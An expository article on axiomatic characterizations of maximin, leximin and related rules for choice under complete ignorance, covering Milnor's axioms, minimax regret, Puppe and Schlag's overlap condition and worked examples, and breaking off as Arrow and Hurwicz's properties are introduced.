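# Axiomatic characterizations of maximin and leximin for decisions under complete ignorance

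## Choosing between acts when no probabilities are available

Maximin and leximin are rules for choosing between options when the chooser has no probabilities for what might happen. Maximin ranks options by their worst possible result. Leximin does the same, but if two options have equally bad worst results, it compares their second-worst results, then their third-worst, and so on. Since about 1950, economists, mathematicians and philosophers have worked out which general principles of choice, or axioms, lead to maximin, to leximin, or to some other rule.

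### The decision table

An *act* is an option, a *state* is a way the world might be, and each act has one *outcome* in each state. The whole problem can therefore be represented by a table with a row for each act and a column for each state. Each entry is a utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is for the chooser. *Decision Theory* (Hansson 1994) uses the example of choosing whether to carry an umbrella.

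| | It rains | It does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 15 | 15 |
| No umbrella | 0 | 18 |

Suppose the chance of rain is 10%. The standard method, expected utility, multiplies each utility by the probability of its state and adds up the results. Taking the umbrella scores 15 and leaving it at home scores 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, so leaving it is the better choice. If the chance of rain is 50%, the scores are 15 and 9, so taking it is better. The two acts score equally when the probability of rain is one in six.

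Now suppose that the chooser has won a holiday in a secret place and has no idea how often it rains there. The table is the same as before, so the chooser knows the possible states and outcomes, but has no probabilities for the states by which to multiply the utilities. This situation is called *complete ignorance*. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, takes the phrase to mean that the chooser cannot satisfy the axioms of subjective probability, which rules out personal degrees of belief as well as measured frequencies.

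Complete ignorance is an extreme case. Hansson points out that on an ordinary morning people know at least that the chance of rain is above 5% and below 99%, and perhaps most decisions involve this kind of partial knowledge. A chooser can also know even less than in complete ignorance and be unable to list the states. Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis (2010), in *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, reserve the term for that condition and call choice with states but no probabilities "strict uncertainty". Their example shows why the states matter. Outcome A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than D. One act gives A or C, and another gives B or D. If there are two states, and the first act gives A when the second gives B, and C when the second gives D, then the first act is better in both states. A chooser who doesn't know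 how the outcomes match up by state can't use that reason to choose the first act.

### Five rules and one table

Three acts, f, g and h, are enough to bring out most of the differences between the rules.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| g | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| h | 9 | 1 | 3 |

Write a(s) for the utility of act a in state s, and n for the number of states.

**Maximin** ranks act a at least as high as act b exactly when min a(s) ≥ min b(s). John von Neumann proposed it for play against an intelligent opponent, and Abraham Wald extended it to choices where the outcome depends on nature instead of an opponent. Each of the three acts has a worst outcome of 1, so maximin ranks them equally. The tie between f and g is odd, since f is better in state 2 and no worse in any other state.

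**Leximin** sorts the outcomes of each act a from worst to best, a₍₁₎ ≤ a₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ a₍ₙ₎, and ranks a above b when a₍ᵢ₎ > b₍ᵢ₎ at the first place i where their sorted lists differ. If the lists are identical, the acts tie. Here the lists are (1, 4, 9) for f, (1, 2, 9) for g and (1, 3, 9) for h. They first differ in the second place, where 4 > 3 > 2, so leximin ranks f above h and h above g.

**The protective criterion** compares two acts only in the states where one has a better outcome than the other. Let D be the set of states where a(s) ≠ b(s). Then a ranks at least as high as b exactly when the minimum of a(s) over D is at least the minimum of b(s) over D. If D is empty, the acts tie. The acts f and g differ only in state 2, where f gives 4 and g gives 2, so f ranks above g. But f and h differ in all three states and each has a worst outcome of 1, so they tie, and h ties with g for the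 same reason. This is awkward because f ranks above g even though both tie with h.

Fortemps and Pirlot (2004) show in *Conjoint axiomatization of Min, DiscriMin and LexiMin* that whenever maximin ranks one act strictly above another, so does the protective criterion (their "DiscriMin"), and whenever the protective criterion does, so does leximin. The three rules therefore never rank two acts in opposite orders, but they differ in how many ties they break. In the table, maximin breaks none of the three pairwise ties, the protective criterion breaks one, and leximin breaks all three. The same problem with maximin arises in Fortemps and Pirlot's example of assigning five tasks to five workers. One assignment gives the workers satisfaction levels of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and another gives 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7. Maximin cannot separate them because it compares only the lowest levels,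 which are both 0.4.

**The Laplace rule** treats all states as equally probable and maximizes expected utility, so an act's score is the sum of its a(s) divided by n. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, separates the rule into two steps, first assigning equal probabilities by the principle of indifference and then maximizing expected utility. The totals are 14 for f, 12 for g and 13 for h, so the ranking is again f over h over g.

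**The Hurwicz rule** ranks acts by a fixed weighted average of their best and worst outcomes, α × max a(s) + (1 − α) × min a(s), where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures optimism. The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced it in a discussion paper in February 1951, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), though Hansson notes that G. L. S. Shackle had raised the idea in 1949. The rule is maximin when α = 0 and maximax, which ranks acts by their best outcome alone, when α = 1. Maskin uses α as the weight on the best outcome, as here, while Hansson uses it as the weight on the worst. The acts f, g and h all have a best outcome of 9 and a worst of 1, so each scores 1 + 8α and every Hurwicz rule ranks them equally.

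### Levels and differences

Leximin and the Laplace rule agree about f, g and h, but they disagree about how h = (9, 1, 3) compares with another act, k = (4, 4, 4). Leximin ranks k higher because its worst outcome is 4, while the worst outcome of h is 1. The Laplace rule ranks h higher because its outcomes total 13, while those of k total 12.

If h's best outcome is lowered from 9 to 5, the order of the outcomes stays the same, since 5 is still above 4. But h's total falls to 9, so the Laplace rule now ranks k above h. The Hurwicz rule with α = ½ also reverses its ranking, because h's score falls from 5 to 3 while k's stays at 4. Maximin, leximin and the protective criterion rank k above h in both cases.

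The rules require different information about outcomes. For maximin, leximin and the protective criterion, the chooser only has to rank outcomes, but the ranking must cover outcomes in different states, such as whether the outcome of k in state 1 is better than the outcome of h in state 2. The Laplace and Hurwicz rules also require the sizes of the differences between outcomes. Economists usually get those sizes from the method of von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which derives utilities from a person's preferences among lotteries with known probabilities. Maskin finds it a bit odd to rely on preferences about probabilities in a theory of choice without them, so he proves one set of theorems with such utilities and another without.

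### The axioms

Most of the axioms in this literature date from the early 1950s, when Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) analyzed the existing decision rules axiomatically. Eleven of the axioms matter for maximin, leximin and competing rules.

| Axiom | What it requires | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The ranking of acts is complete (any two acts are comparable) and transitive. | |
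| Symmetry | Relabelling states or acts does not change the ranking. | |
| Strict dominance | An act that is better in every state ranks higher. | Strong domination |
| Strong dominance | An act that is at least as good in every state and better in some state ranks higher. | Admissibility |
| Duplication | Splitting a state into copies with the same outcomes does not change the ranking. | Column duplication; deletion of repetitious states; state-individuation invariance |
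| Separability | States in which the compared acts have equally good outcomes do not affect their ranking. | Independence of non-discriminating states |
| Menu independence | Adding an option does not change how the other options rank. | Row adjunction; expansion consistency |
| Continuity | A ranking that holds all along a converging series of problems does not reverse in the limit. | |
| Convexity | An even mixture of two equally ranked acts is at least as good as either. | |
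| Ordinality | Only the order of outcomes matters, not the size of the differences between them. | |
| Weak pessimism | In at least one case the chooser takes an act over another whose best outcome is better. | |

Maximin violates separability, which requires that changing an outcome two acts share doesn't change their ranking. Maximin ties the acts f = (1, 4) and g = (1, 2), but if their shared outcome in state 1 rises from 1 to 5, it ranks f above g because their worst outcomes are now 4 and 2. Leximin violates continuity. It ranks each of the acts (1.1, 2), (1.01, 2), (1.001, 2) and so on above (1, 9), since each has a better worst outcome, but it ranks their limit (1, 2) below (1, 9). In convexity, the "mixture" is an act whose utility in each state is halfway between those of the two original acts, so the even mixture of (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (1, 1).

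Maskin thinks duplication captures ignorance better than any other property on the list, because someone with no probabilities has no reason to care how finely a description divides the states. The Laplace rule violates duplication. Hansson observes that in the umbrella case the rule gives dry weather a probability of one half, but if the chooser divides rain into light and heavy rain, that probability drops to one third. Leximin violates duplication too, which matters a great deal for Gustafsson's proof that five plausible axioms conflict.

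The dominance axioms have inconsistent names in the literature. Milnor's "strong domination" concerns an act that is better in *every* state. Gustafsson calls the same axiom the *weak* principle of statewise dominance, because it applies to fewer pairs of acts and is therefore logically weaker. Maskin calls it strict dominance, and uses "weak dominance" for the requirement that an act at least as good in every state should rank at least as high. Here *strict dominance* means the axiom about acts that are better in every state, and *strong dominance* means the more demanding axiom, which also covers acts that are better in some states and equally good in the rest. Strict dominance does not apply to f and g, because they are equally good in states 1 and 3, but strong dominance requires ranking f above g. Maximin and every Hurwicz rule rank the two acts equally, and so violate strong dominance.

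### What a characterization proves

A *characterization* is a theorem that a particular rule is the only rule that satisfies a list of axioms. An impossibility theorem, by contrast, shows that no rule can satisfy a given list (Endriss and Schmidtlein 2025, *What's in an axiom?*).

Ordering, symmetry, menu independence and strong dominance together rank f above h = (9, 1, 3) and h above g. The derivation first adds to the menu the act f* = (9, 1, 4), which has the same outcomes as f in different states. Symmetry and ordering rank f* equal to f. Strong dominance ranks f* above h, since the two differ only in state 3, where f* is better. By transitivity f ranks above h, and by menu independence it still does when f* is removed. The same steps with h* = (1, 3, 9) rank h above g.

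Anyone who accepts these four axioms must rank f over h over g. Keeping maximin or a Hurwicz rule requires giving up strong dominance, and keeping the protective criterion requires giving up ordering. The four axioms do not yet characterize a single rule, because leximin and the Laplace rule both satisfy them but disagree about k and h. Adding ordinality excludes the Laplace rule but not leximax, which works like leximin but compares the best outcomes first, so weak pessimism is added to exclude leximax.

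These results do not show that the axioms are true. Endriss and Schmidtlein note that an axiom about voting rules is a property that seems obviously desirable, whereas an axiom in logic is one that seems obviously true. They add that the case for a voting axiom has to come from outside the formal system. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, warns that a principle that is sensible for bets at a casino may fail where nobody can foresee all the possibilities, just as Euclid's geometry works for small triangles on the ground but fails for large ones because the earth is round. Fortemps and Pirlot offer their axioms as descriptions of how each rule responds when outcomes get better or worse, rather than as principles of rationality, so that a decision-maker can pick the rule that suits the problem.

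One rule can have several characterizations. Maskin gives two lists of axioms for maximin, which share ordering, symmetry, strict dominance, duplication and continuity. One list adds convexity, and the other adds ordinality and weak pessimism. A critic who rejects convexity therefore still has to answer the argument from ordinality and weak pessimism.

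## Milnor's axioms for games against nature

Milnor wrote *Games Against Nature* in 1951 as a memorandum for the RAND Corporation and published a version in the 1954 collection *Decision Processes*. According to the blog essay *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion*, he had just finished his undergraduate degree and was starting a doctorate on knot theory. In a game against nature, nature determines the state but has no stake in the outcome, so the chooser can't predict the state from an opponent's interests.

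Milnor compared four existing rules for games against nature: the Laplace rule, maximin, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage had proposed. He showed that each rule is the only one to satisfy a certain subset of a single list of axioms. Hurwicz had already characterized a wider family of rules, and *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* traces the axioms for that result to a discussion paper by the statistician Herman Chernoff.

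### Minimax regret

Minimax regret ranks acts by how much the chooser might turn out to have missed. The *regret* of an act in a state is the best utility that any available act gives in that state, minus the utility of the act itself. An act's score is its largest regret in any state:

R(a) = max over s of [ (max over available b of b(s)) − a(s) ]

The act with the smallest score ranks highest. Sinn (1980) credits the rule to Niehans, who published it in 1948, and to Savage.

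*Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) gives the example of the acts p = (0, 20) and q = (1, 10). Regret is the shortfall from the best outcome available in each state, so p has regrets of 1 and 0 in states 1 and 2, and q has regrets of 0 and 10. Minimax regret therefore ranks p above q, while maximin ranks q above p because q's worst outcome is 1 and p's is 0. If q gave 19.5 in state 2, its largest regret would be 0.5, and minimax regret would also rank q above p.

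Now add a third act, r = (12, 0).

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | Largest regret with p and q available | Largest regret with p, q and r available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 20 | 1 | 12 |
| q | 1 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| r | 12 | 0 | | 20 |

Adding r raises the best outcome in state 1 from 1 to 12, so p's regret there rises from 1 to 12. This moves q ahead of p even though the rule ranks r last, which violates menu independence. Binmore (2015), in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory*, calls minimax regret a "non-starter" as a theory of rational decision for this reason, while acknowledging that Charles Manski has defended it vigorously. A defender can reply that r changes how much the chooser could miss out on in state 1, even if no one would choose r.

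Milnor's axioms for minimax regret include a limited form of menu independence called *special row adjunction*. It requires that adding an act not change the ranking of the others if, in every state, some act already on the menu is at least as good as the new one. Such an act cannot raise the best outcome in any state, so the regrets of the existing acts stay the same. The axiom does not cover adding r, which is better than both p and q in state 1.

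### Four rules and ten axioms

Seven of Milnor's ten axioms are familiar: ordering, symmetry, strict dominance, menu independence, duplication, continuity and convexity. The other three are special row adjunction, linearity and column linearity. *Linearity* requires that multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every utility, leave the ranking unchanged. *Column linearity* requires that adding the same number to every act's utility in one state only leave the ranking unchanged.

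TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call column linearity "bonus invariance", meaning that a bonus that every act receives in a given state should not affect the choice. Maximin violates this. With a bonus of 15 in state 1, p becomes (15, 20) and q becomes (16, 10), so the worst outcomes are now 15 and 10 and maximin switches from q to p. A maximin chooser can explain the switch by saying that the bonus removes the danger from state 1. Puppe and Schlag find little intuitive appeal in column linearity and replace it with another axiom.

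The table shows which axioms characterize each rule. "Used" marks an axiom in the characterization, "holds" marks one that the rule satisfies but that is not part of the characterization, and "fails" marks one that the rule violates. The characterizations of the Laplace rule, maximin and the Hurwicz rule follow Maskin's restatement of Milnor's theorems, and the one for minimax regret follows Puppe and Schlag's.

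| Axiom | Laplace | Maximin | Hurwicz (α > 0) | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | used | used | used | used |
| Symmetry | used | used | used | used |
| Strict dominance | used | used | used | used |
| Menu independence | used | used | used | fails |
| Special row adjunction | holds | holds | holds | used |
| Duplication | fails | used | used | used |
| Continuity | holds | used | used | used |
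| Linearity | holds | holds | used | holds |
| Column linearity | used | fails | fails | used |
| Convexity | holds | used | fails | used |

The Laplace theorem has a short proof, which an example illustrates. The acts (9, 1, 3) and (4, 4, 5) both total 13. Symmetry allows sorting each act from worst to best, which gives (1, 3, 9) and (4, 4, 5). Column linearity then allows subtracting the smaller entry in each column from both acts, leaving (0, 0, 4) and (3, 1, 0). Sorting and subtracting again leaves (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), which tie by symmetry, so the original acts tie as well. The same steps work for any two acts with equal totals. If the totals differ, adding the same amount to every outcome of the lower-total act can make them equal, so the raised act ties with the higher-total act. The raised act is better than the original lower-total act by strict dominance, so the higher-total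 act is better too.

To derive the Hurwicz rule, suppose that only an act's best and worst outcomes count. By strict dominance and continuity, some sure amount α between 0 and 1 ties with the act (0, 1), though the axioms don't determine which amount. By linearity, multiplying by M − m and adding m preserves the tie, so an act with worst outcome m and best outcome M ties with the sure amount m + α(M − m), which is its Hurwicz score. For example, a chooser who is indifferent between (0, 1) and a sure 0.3 must also be indifferent between (1, 9) and a sure 3.4.

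The proof of the minimax regret theorem reuses the proof for maximin. Subtracting the best entry in each column from every entry in that column turns p and q into (−1, 0) and (0, −10), which are their regrets with a minus sign. By column linearity, this does not change the ranking. Applying maximin to the new table is the same as applying minimax regret to the old one.

### The proof for maximin

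Milnor's argument for maximin has three steps.

The first step is to show that the order of an act's outcomes does not affect its ranking. Suppose the chooser ranks a = (9, 1, 3) above b = (1, 9, 3). Swapping the labels of states 1 and 2 gives a the row (1, 9, 3) and b the row (9, 1, 3), and by symmetry a still ranks above b. But this is the original table with the names of the acts exchanged, so symmetry also requires b, which now has the row (9, 1, 3), to rank above a. The contradiction shows that the two acts tie. Menu independence extends the tie to every menu that contains them. A series of such swaps can put the outcomes in any order, so by transitivity an act ties with every reordering of its outcomes.

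The second step shows that only an act's best and worst outcomes matter. It uses a slightly broader form of dominance than the one on the list: an act at least as good as another in every state ranks at least as high. This follows from strict dominance and continuity. Raising every outcome of the first act by a small amount makes it better than the second in every state, so strict dominance ranks it higher. As that amount shrinks to zero, continuity prevents the ranking from reversing. Duplication makes it irrelevant how many states an outcome occurs in, so (1, 1, 9) ties with (1, 9, 9). An act such as (1, 4, 9) is at least as good as the first of these in every state and no better than the second in any, so by the broader form of dominance it ties with both.

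The third step uses convexity. Let m be an act's worst outcome and M its best. The acts (m, m, M) and (m, M, m) tie because they differ only in order. By convexity, their even mixture, (m, (m+M)/2, (m+M)/2), is at least as good as either. Its worst outcome is still m, but its best is only halfway from m to M. By the second step, the mixture ties with (m, m, (m+M)/2), and the same argument can be repeated with that act and its reordering.

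With m = 1 and M = 9, the best outcome falls from 9 to 5, then to 3, 2, 1.5 and so on. Each new act is at least as good as (1, 1, 9). The sequence converges to (1, 1, 1), so by continuity a sure 1 is also at least as good as (1, 1, 9). By dominance, (1, 1, 9) is at least as good as a sure 1, so the two are equally good.

Every act therefore ties with a sure outcome equal to its worst outcome. Strict dominance ranks better sure outcomes above worse ones, so by transitivity acts are ranked by their worst outcomes, which is the maximin rule. Conversely, it is routine to check that maximin satisfies all seven axioms. For convexity, for example, if two acts both have a worst outcome of 1, averaging them cannot produce an outcome below 1.

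The argument holds however large the best outcome is. If M is a million instead of 9, the best outcome falls below 2 after 20 halvings, and (1, 1, 1,000,000) is still tied with a sure 1.

Continuity is needed only for ties between acts with equally bad worst outcomes. To show that a sure 1.1 ranks above (1, 1, 9), the chooser can stop once the best outcome is below 1.1, after seven halvings, and apply strict dominance. Maskin proves a version without continuity that assumes the broader form of dominance directly. The rule then chooses only acts that maximin would choose, but it may exclude some of them. For instance, it may rank (1, 9) above a sure 1. It still can't rank (1, 100) above (1, 9), since the halving argument ties those two without a limit.

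### How convexity leads to caution

Without convexity, the other six axioms also allow maximax, which ties (9, 1) with (1, 9) and ranks their mixture (5, 5) below both. *Characterizing cautious choice* (Mosquera, Borm and colleagues, 2008) gives a characterization that covers infinite sets of acts and states, and maximax also fails the paper's convexity axiom.

A rule can satisfy convexity without being especially cautious, as the Laplace rule does. The acts (1, 1, 9) and (1, 9, 1) and their mixture (1, 5, 5) all total 11, so the three are equally good under the Laplace rule. The mixture halves the gain above 1 but provides it in twice as many states, which leaves the total unchanged.

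The caution comes from combining convexity with duplication. By convexity, a gain of 4 in two states is at least as good as a gain of 8 in one. By the second step of the proof, which relies on duplication, a gain of 4 in two states is no better than a gain of 4 in one. Together they imply that a gain of 4 in one state is as good as a gain of 8 in one state, and the argument can be repeated with smaller and smaller gains, down to nothing. A person might find each axiom attractive and still be surprised by this result. Someone who likes convexity because spreading a gain over more states makes it more secure has a reason to reject duplication, which gives no credit for the extra state.

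Whether a Hurwicz chooser satisfies convexity also depends on the number of states. With α = 0.3, the chooser satisfies it on the two-state acts (9, 1) and (1, 9). Each act scores 3.4, and their mixture, a sure 5, scores 5. Mixing is a hedge here because it raises the worst outcome from 1 to 5. On (1, 1, 9) and (1, 9, 1), each act again scores 3.4, but the mixture (1, 5, 5) scores only 2.2, because mixing leaves the worst outcome at 1 and lowers the best from 9 to 5. Milnor's proof needs convexity in this second kind of case, where hedging against disaster is no reason to accept it.

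Mosquera and colleagues give a different reason for accepting convexity, which they describe as a standard risk-neutrality property. They say that a person who ranks two acts equally should not mind tossing a coin to decide between them. Whichever way the coin lands, the person gets an equally good act.

But a person can accept the coin toss and still reject the axiom. If the coin lands first, the chooser holds either (1, 1, 9) or (1, 9, 1), and each has a best outcome of 9. In Milnor's table the state comes first. In states 2 and 3 the chooser then has an even chance of 1 or 9, which the table records as 5, so the row is (1, 5, 5) and its best outcome is 5. A Hurwicz chooser who values acts after the coin has landed has no reason to mind the toss or to value (1, 5, 5) as highly as (1, 1, 9).

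Binmore uses coins to reach a different rule. Suppose a prize is worth 1 and no prize is worth 0, and the chooser knows nothing about whether an event E will happen. One bet uses a first fair coin if E happens and a second fair coin if it doesn't, and pays on heads. Another bet uses a single fair coin in either case. Binmore requires the chooser to be indifferent between them. In the two-coin bet, both coins land heads with probability ¼, and the chooser wins regardless of E. Both land tails with probability ¼, and the chooser loses regardless. Otherwise the prize depends on E, and a Hurwicz chooser values that at α. The two-coin bet is therefore worth ¼ + α/2, which equals the single coin's value of ½ only if α = ½. So Binmore argues that a rational person who uses the Hurwicz rule must give the best and worst outcomes equal weight, while Milnor's convexity axiom gives the best outcome no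 weight. The results differ because the coins enter the evaluation at different points. If the chooser evaluates each state separately, as in Milnor's table, both of Binmore's bets give an even chance of winning in every state, and the comparison places no limit on α.

Convexity also requires a utility scale on which (m + M)/2 is meaningful. Maskin points out that Milnor's proof assumes an outcome with utility halfway between the worst and the best. The von Neumann–Morgenstern method guarantees one, because an even lottery between the two has that utility. Milnor's derivation of maximin therefore depends on differences in utility, although the rule itself uses only the order of outcomes.

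Maskin shows how to do without the distances. He replaces convexity with an axiom requiring that if two acts are both optimal, so is any available act whose outcome in every state either lies between theirs or is as good as both. To ensure there are enough outcomes, he also assumes that a third outcome always lies between any two that are not equally good. The proof is then shorter because it doesn't need repeated halving. The act (1, 1.01, 1.01) lies between (1, 1, 9) and (1, 9, 1) in the required sense, so it is at least as good as either of them.

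The substitute is much harder to accept than convexity. An even mixture of (1, 1, 9) and (1, 9, 1) keeps their total of 11, but (1, 1.01, 1.01) totals only 3.02, so the Laplace rule satisfies convexity and violates the substitute. No coin toss between the original acts would produce outcomes so close to the worst. Adopting such an axiom comes close to assuming the pessimism that the theorem is meant to derive.

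### Conflicts among the axioms

No rule satisfies all ten axioms. The Laplace rule is the only one that satisfies ordering, symmetry, strict dominance, menu independence and column linearity, and it violates duplication. It ranks (3, 0) above (0, 2), but if the second state is split in two, the acts become (3, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 2), with totals of 3 and 4, and the ranking reverses. Any rule that satisfies ordering, symmetry and strict dominance must therefore violate at least one of menu independence, column linearity and duplication. Minimax regret violates the first, maximin and the Hurwicz rule violate the second, and the Laplace rule violates the third.

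According to Gustafsson, Binmore's *Rational Decisions* (2009) treats five of Milnor's axioms as indispensable: ordering, symmetry, strict dominance, menu independence and duplication. Binmore defends duplication by challenging the Laplace rule. He asks why, if we are completely ignorant about the states, we should accept a principle that treats two copies of a state as different states with equal probabilities.

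Binmore's list excludes the Laplace rule, leximin and minimax regret. It allows both maximin and every version of the Hurwicz rule because it omits convexity. The challenge works well against the Laplace rule, whose rankings change with the description of the states. It is less clear that the challenge supports combining duplication with the other four axioms. Together with continuity, the five axioms imply that (1, 9, 9) is no better than (1, 1, 9), although the first act is better in state 2 and equally good in the other states.

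Strong dominance forbids that tie. Gustafsson treats strong dominance as widely accepted and cites several works for it, including the 1954 version of Milnor's paper. Of Milnor's four rules, only the Laplace rule satisfies it. Minimax regret violates it when the acts are (0, 4), (0, 3) and (10, 0). The first two both have a largest regret of 10, so they tie, even though (0, 4) is never worse than (0, 3) and is better in state 2. Milnor's list for maximin includes only strict dominance. Replacing it with strong dominance would make the list inconsistent, and Gustafsson uses this conflict to argue that duplication is the axiom to reject.

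*A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* also rejects duplication and tries to repair the Hurwicz rule. It sorts an act's outcomes from worst to best and scores the act by a weighted sum, with a fixed weight for each position and weights that add up to 1. If every weight is above zero, the rule satisfies strong dominance, because improving any outcome raises the score. The rule is sensible, but its axioms are too strong. One of them requires that if a ties with b and c ties with d, then a + c ties with b + d. By symmetry, (1, 0) ties with (0, 1). Adding (1, 0) to both makes (2, 0) tie with (1, 1), which is possible only if the two positions have equal weight. The axioms therefore allow only the Laplace rule. To allow unequal weights, the axiom would have to cover only acts whose outcomes rank the states in the same order.

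Maximin can violate even strict dominance if there are infinitely many states. Suppose that in each state n = 1, 2, 3, ..., one act gives 1/n and another gives 2/n. The second act is better in every state. But the outcomes of both acts get arbitrarily close to 0 without reaching it, so neither has a worst outcome, and a maximin rule that uses the greatest lower bound instead ties them at 0. Mosquera and colleagues give an example of this kind and accept the tie. They argue that a rational chooser looks for the best act, while a cautious one tries to avoid disaster, and two acts can be equally exposed to disaster even if one is always better. Their own characterization replaces strict dominance with the requirement that if a rule selects an act, it also selects any available act that is at least as good in every state and better in some. This position is consistent, but someone who defends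 maximin for infinite problems can no longer appeal to strict dominance, the least disputed axiom on Milnor's list.

### States with different possible outcomes

A common objection to maximin is that it concentrates on the state with the lowest outcomes. Puppe and Schlag show that Milnor's axioms lead to this only if the same outcomes are possible in every state. Milnor assumed that they are, but possible outcomes often differ between states. For example, a firm's best possible profit in a recession may be lower than its worst possible profit in a boom.

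In the earlier example, p = (0, 20) and q = (1, 10). Suppose that the only possible outcomes are 0 and 1 in state 1, and 10, 20 and 25 in state 2. Every outcome in state 1 is then worse than every outcome in state 2, so maximin ranks options by their state 1 outcomes alone. It ranks q above p, although q is worse by 10 in state 2 and better by only 1 in state 1.

Puppe and Schlag consider another rule, which divides the states into bad ones, where the possible outcomes are 0 and 1, and good ones, where they are 10, 20 and 25. If all the states are bad, the rule is maximin. Otherwise, it ranks acts only by their worst outcome in the good states. It ranks p above q, since 20 is better than 10, and it satisfies every axiom in Milnor's list for maximin. For example, strict dominance holds because an act that is better in every state is better in the good states. Duplicating a state doesn't change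 the ranking, because the ranking depends only on worst outcomes.

The proof of Milnor's theorem fails here because of symmetry, the only axiom on the list that compares outcomes across states. Showing that (0, 20) ties with (20, 0) requires both acts to be possible, but no act can give 20 in state 1. Symmetry still applies among the bad states and among the good ones, but it doesn't determine how one group compares with the other. If all five outcomes were possible in both states, acts such as (10, 25) and (25, 10) would both be possible, and symmetry would require a tie between them.

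Ignoring the bad states is unattractive, and Puppe and Schlag use the rule only as a counterexample. There are many others. For example, a chooser could add an act's worst outcome in the bad states to its worst outcome in the good states, which gives p a score of 20 and q a score of 11. That rule also satisfies Milnor's axioms, as does one that weights the two groups unequally. So without common outcomes, the axioms don't determine how to trade off the good states against the bad.

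To restore uniqueness, Puppe and Schlag need a condition on outcomes and an extra axiom. The condition, *payoff range overlap*, requires two levels of outcome, one better than the other, such that every state has a possible outcome no better than the lower level and another at least as good as the higher level. Equivalently, for any two states, the best possible outcome in one is strictly better than the worst possible outcome in the other.

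Symmetry can be used only if two different outcomes can be swapped between the states, so ranges that share a single outcome are not enough. Suppose the possible outcomes are 0 and 1 in state 1, and 1 and 20 in state 2. The axioms then permit either ranking of (0, 20) and (1, 1), even though the outcome 1 is possible in both states.

The extra axiom is *C-independence* (certainty independence), which Puppe and Schlag take from Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989). It requires the ranking of acts to stay the same when every act on the menu is mixed, in the same proportions, with an outcome that is equally good in every state. Puppe and Schlag suggest reading the original act's share of the mixture as the chance that the chooser will face the decision. If the decision does not arise, the chooser gets the fixed outcome. On this reading, the axiom requires the chooser to have the same preferences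 before and after learning whether the decision will arise.

Mixing compresses the table into the range that all the states share. Suppose an outcome of 12 is also possible in state 1, so the possible outcomes are 0, 1 and 12 in state 1 and 10, 20 and 25 in state 2. The ranges overlap between 10 and 12. Mixing 5% of each act with 95% of a fixed outcome worth 11 puts every entry in this overlap. Each state can provide the outcome worth 11 by a lottery over its own outcomes.

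| Act | State 1 before mixing | State 2 before mixing | State 1 after mixing | State 2 after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 20 | 10.45 | 11.45 |
| q | 1 | 10 | 10.50 | 10.95 |

After mixing, all four utilities lie between 10 and 12, a range in which either state could produce any of them, so symmetry applies again and Milnor's proof works. The mixed version of q ranks above the mixed version of p because its worst utility is 10.50 rather than 10.45. By C-independence, q then ranks above p. Given overlap, maximin is again the only rule that satisfies C-independence and Milnor's seven axioms.

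Neither p nor q can produce the outcome 12, yet whether 12 is possible in state 1 determines whether the axioms force the chooser to prefer q. A critic of maximin could reasonably ask why the comparison between two acts should depend on an outcome that neither can produce. In the proof, the outcome matters because it allows comparisons with other acts, and ordering and menu independence then use those comparisons to rank p and q.

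Minimax regret has the same weakness, though it is less obvious because the rule compares outcomes only within states. If the ranges of outcomes in different states don't overlap, Milnor's axioms for minimax regret also allow the chooser to ignore either the good states or the bad ones. Puppe and Schlag make minimax regret the only rule that satisfies the axioms again by assuming overlap and using a stronger independence axiom, which allows the added outcome to vary from state to state as long as it is the same for every act.

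They expect overlap to be common in practice. It arises if the chooser has an outside option that pays the same in every state, or can insure against every state. Their economic example is a firm that sets a price from 0 to 4 without knowing its rival's price. The product costs 1 to make, and a single customer, who will pay up to 4, buys from the cheaper firm. If the prices are equal, each firm gets half of the sale on average.

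| Firm's price | Rival charges 0 | Rival charges 1 | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 3 | Rival charges 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −½ | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/2 |

The ranges overlap just below 0, so Milnor's axioms and C-independence require maximin. The prices 1, 2, 3 and 4 all have a worst outcome of 0, so maximin ranks them equally, even though a price of 1 can never earn a profit and a price of 2 never does worse than 1 and sometimes earns ½ or 1. Minimax regret selects a price of 3, where the firm's maximum regret is ½.

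## Arrow and Hurwicz on why only the best and worst outcomes count

Milnor's proof for maximin shows that only an act's best and worst outcomes matter, then uses convexity to eliminate the best. Hurwicz had already studied rules based on these two outcomes, without eliminating the best. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, he proposed his weighted average of the two in a three-page discussion paper for the Cowles Commission, an economics research group. He was mainly interested in the whole class of rules that depend only on the best and worst outcomes, and he characterized that class, rather inelegantly, in another Cowles paper at the end of 1951.

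The economist Kenneth Arrow later helped Hurwicz tidy up the result, and they published it as *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (Arrow and Hurwicz 1972) in a volume of essays in honour of Shackle. They prove that any choice rule with four particular properties ranks acts only by their best and worst outcomes, and never ranks an act lower because one of those two outcomes improves.

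### The four properties

Arrow and Hurwicz begin with choices instead of rankings. A rule selects one or more acts as optimal from every menu. Maskin restates their four properties.

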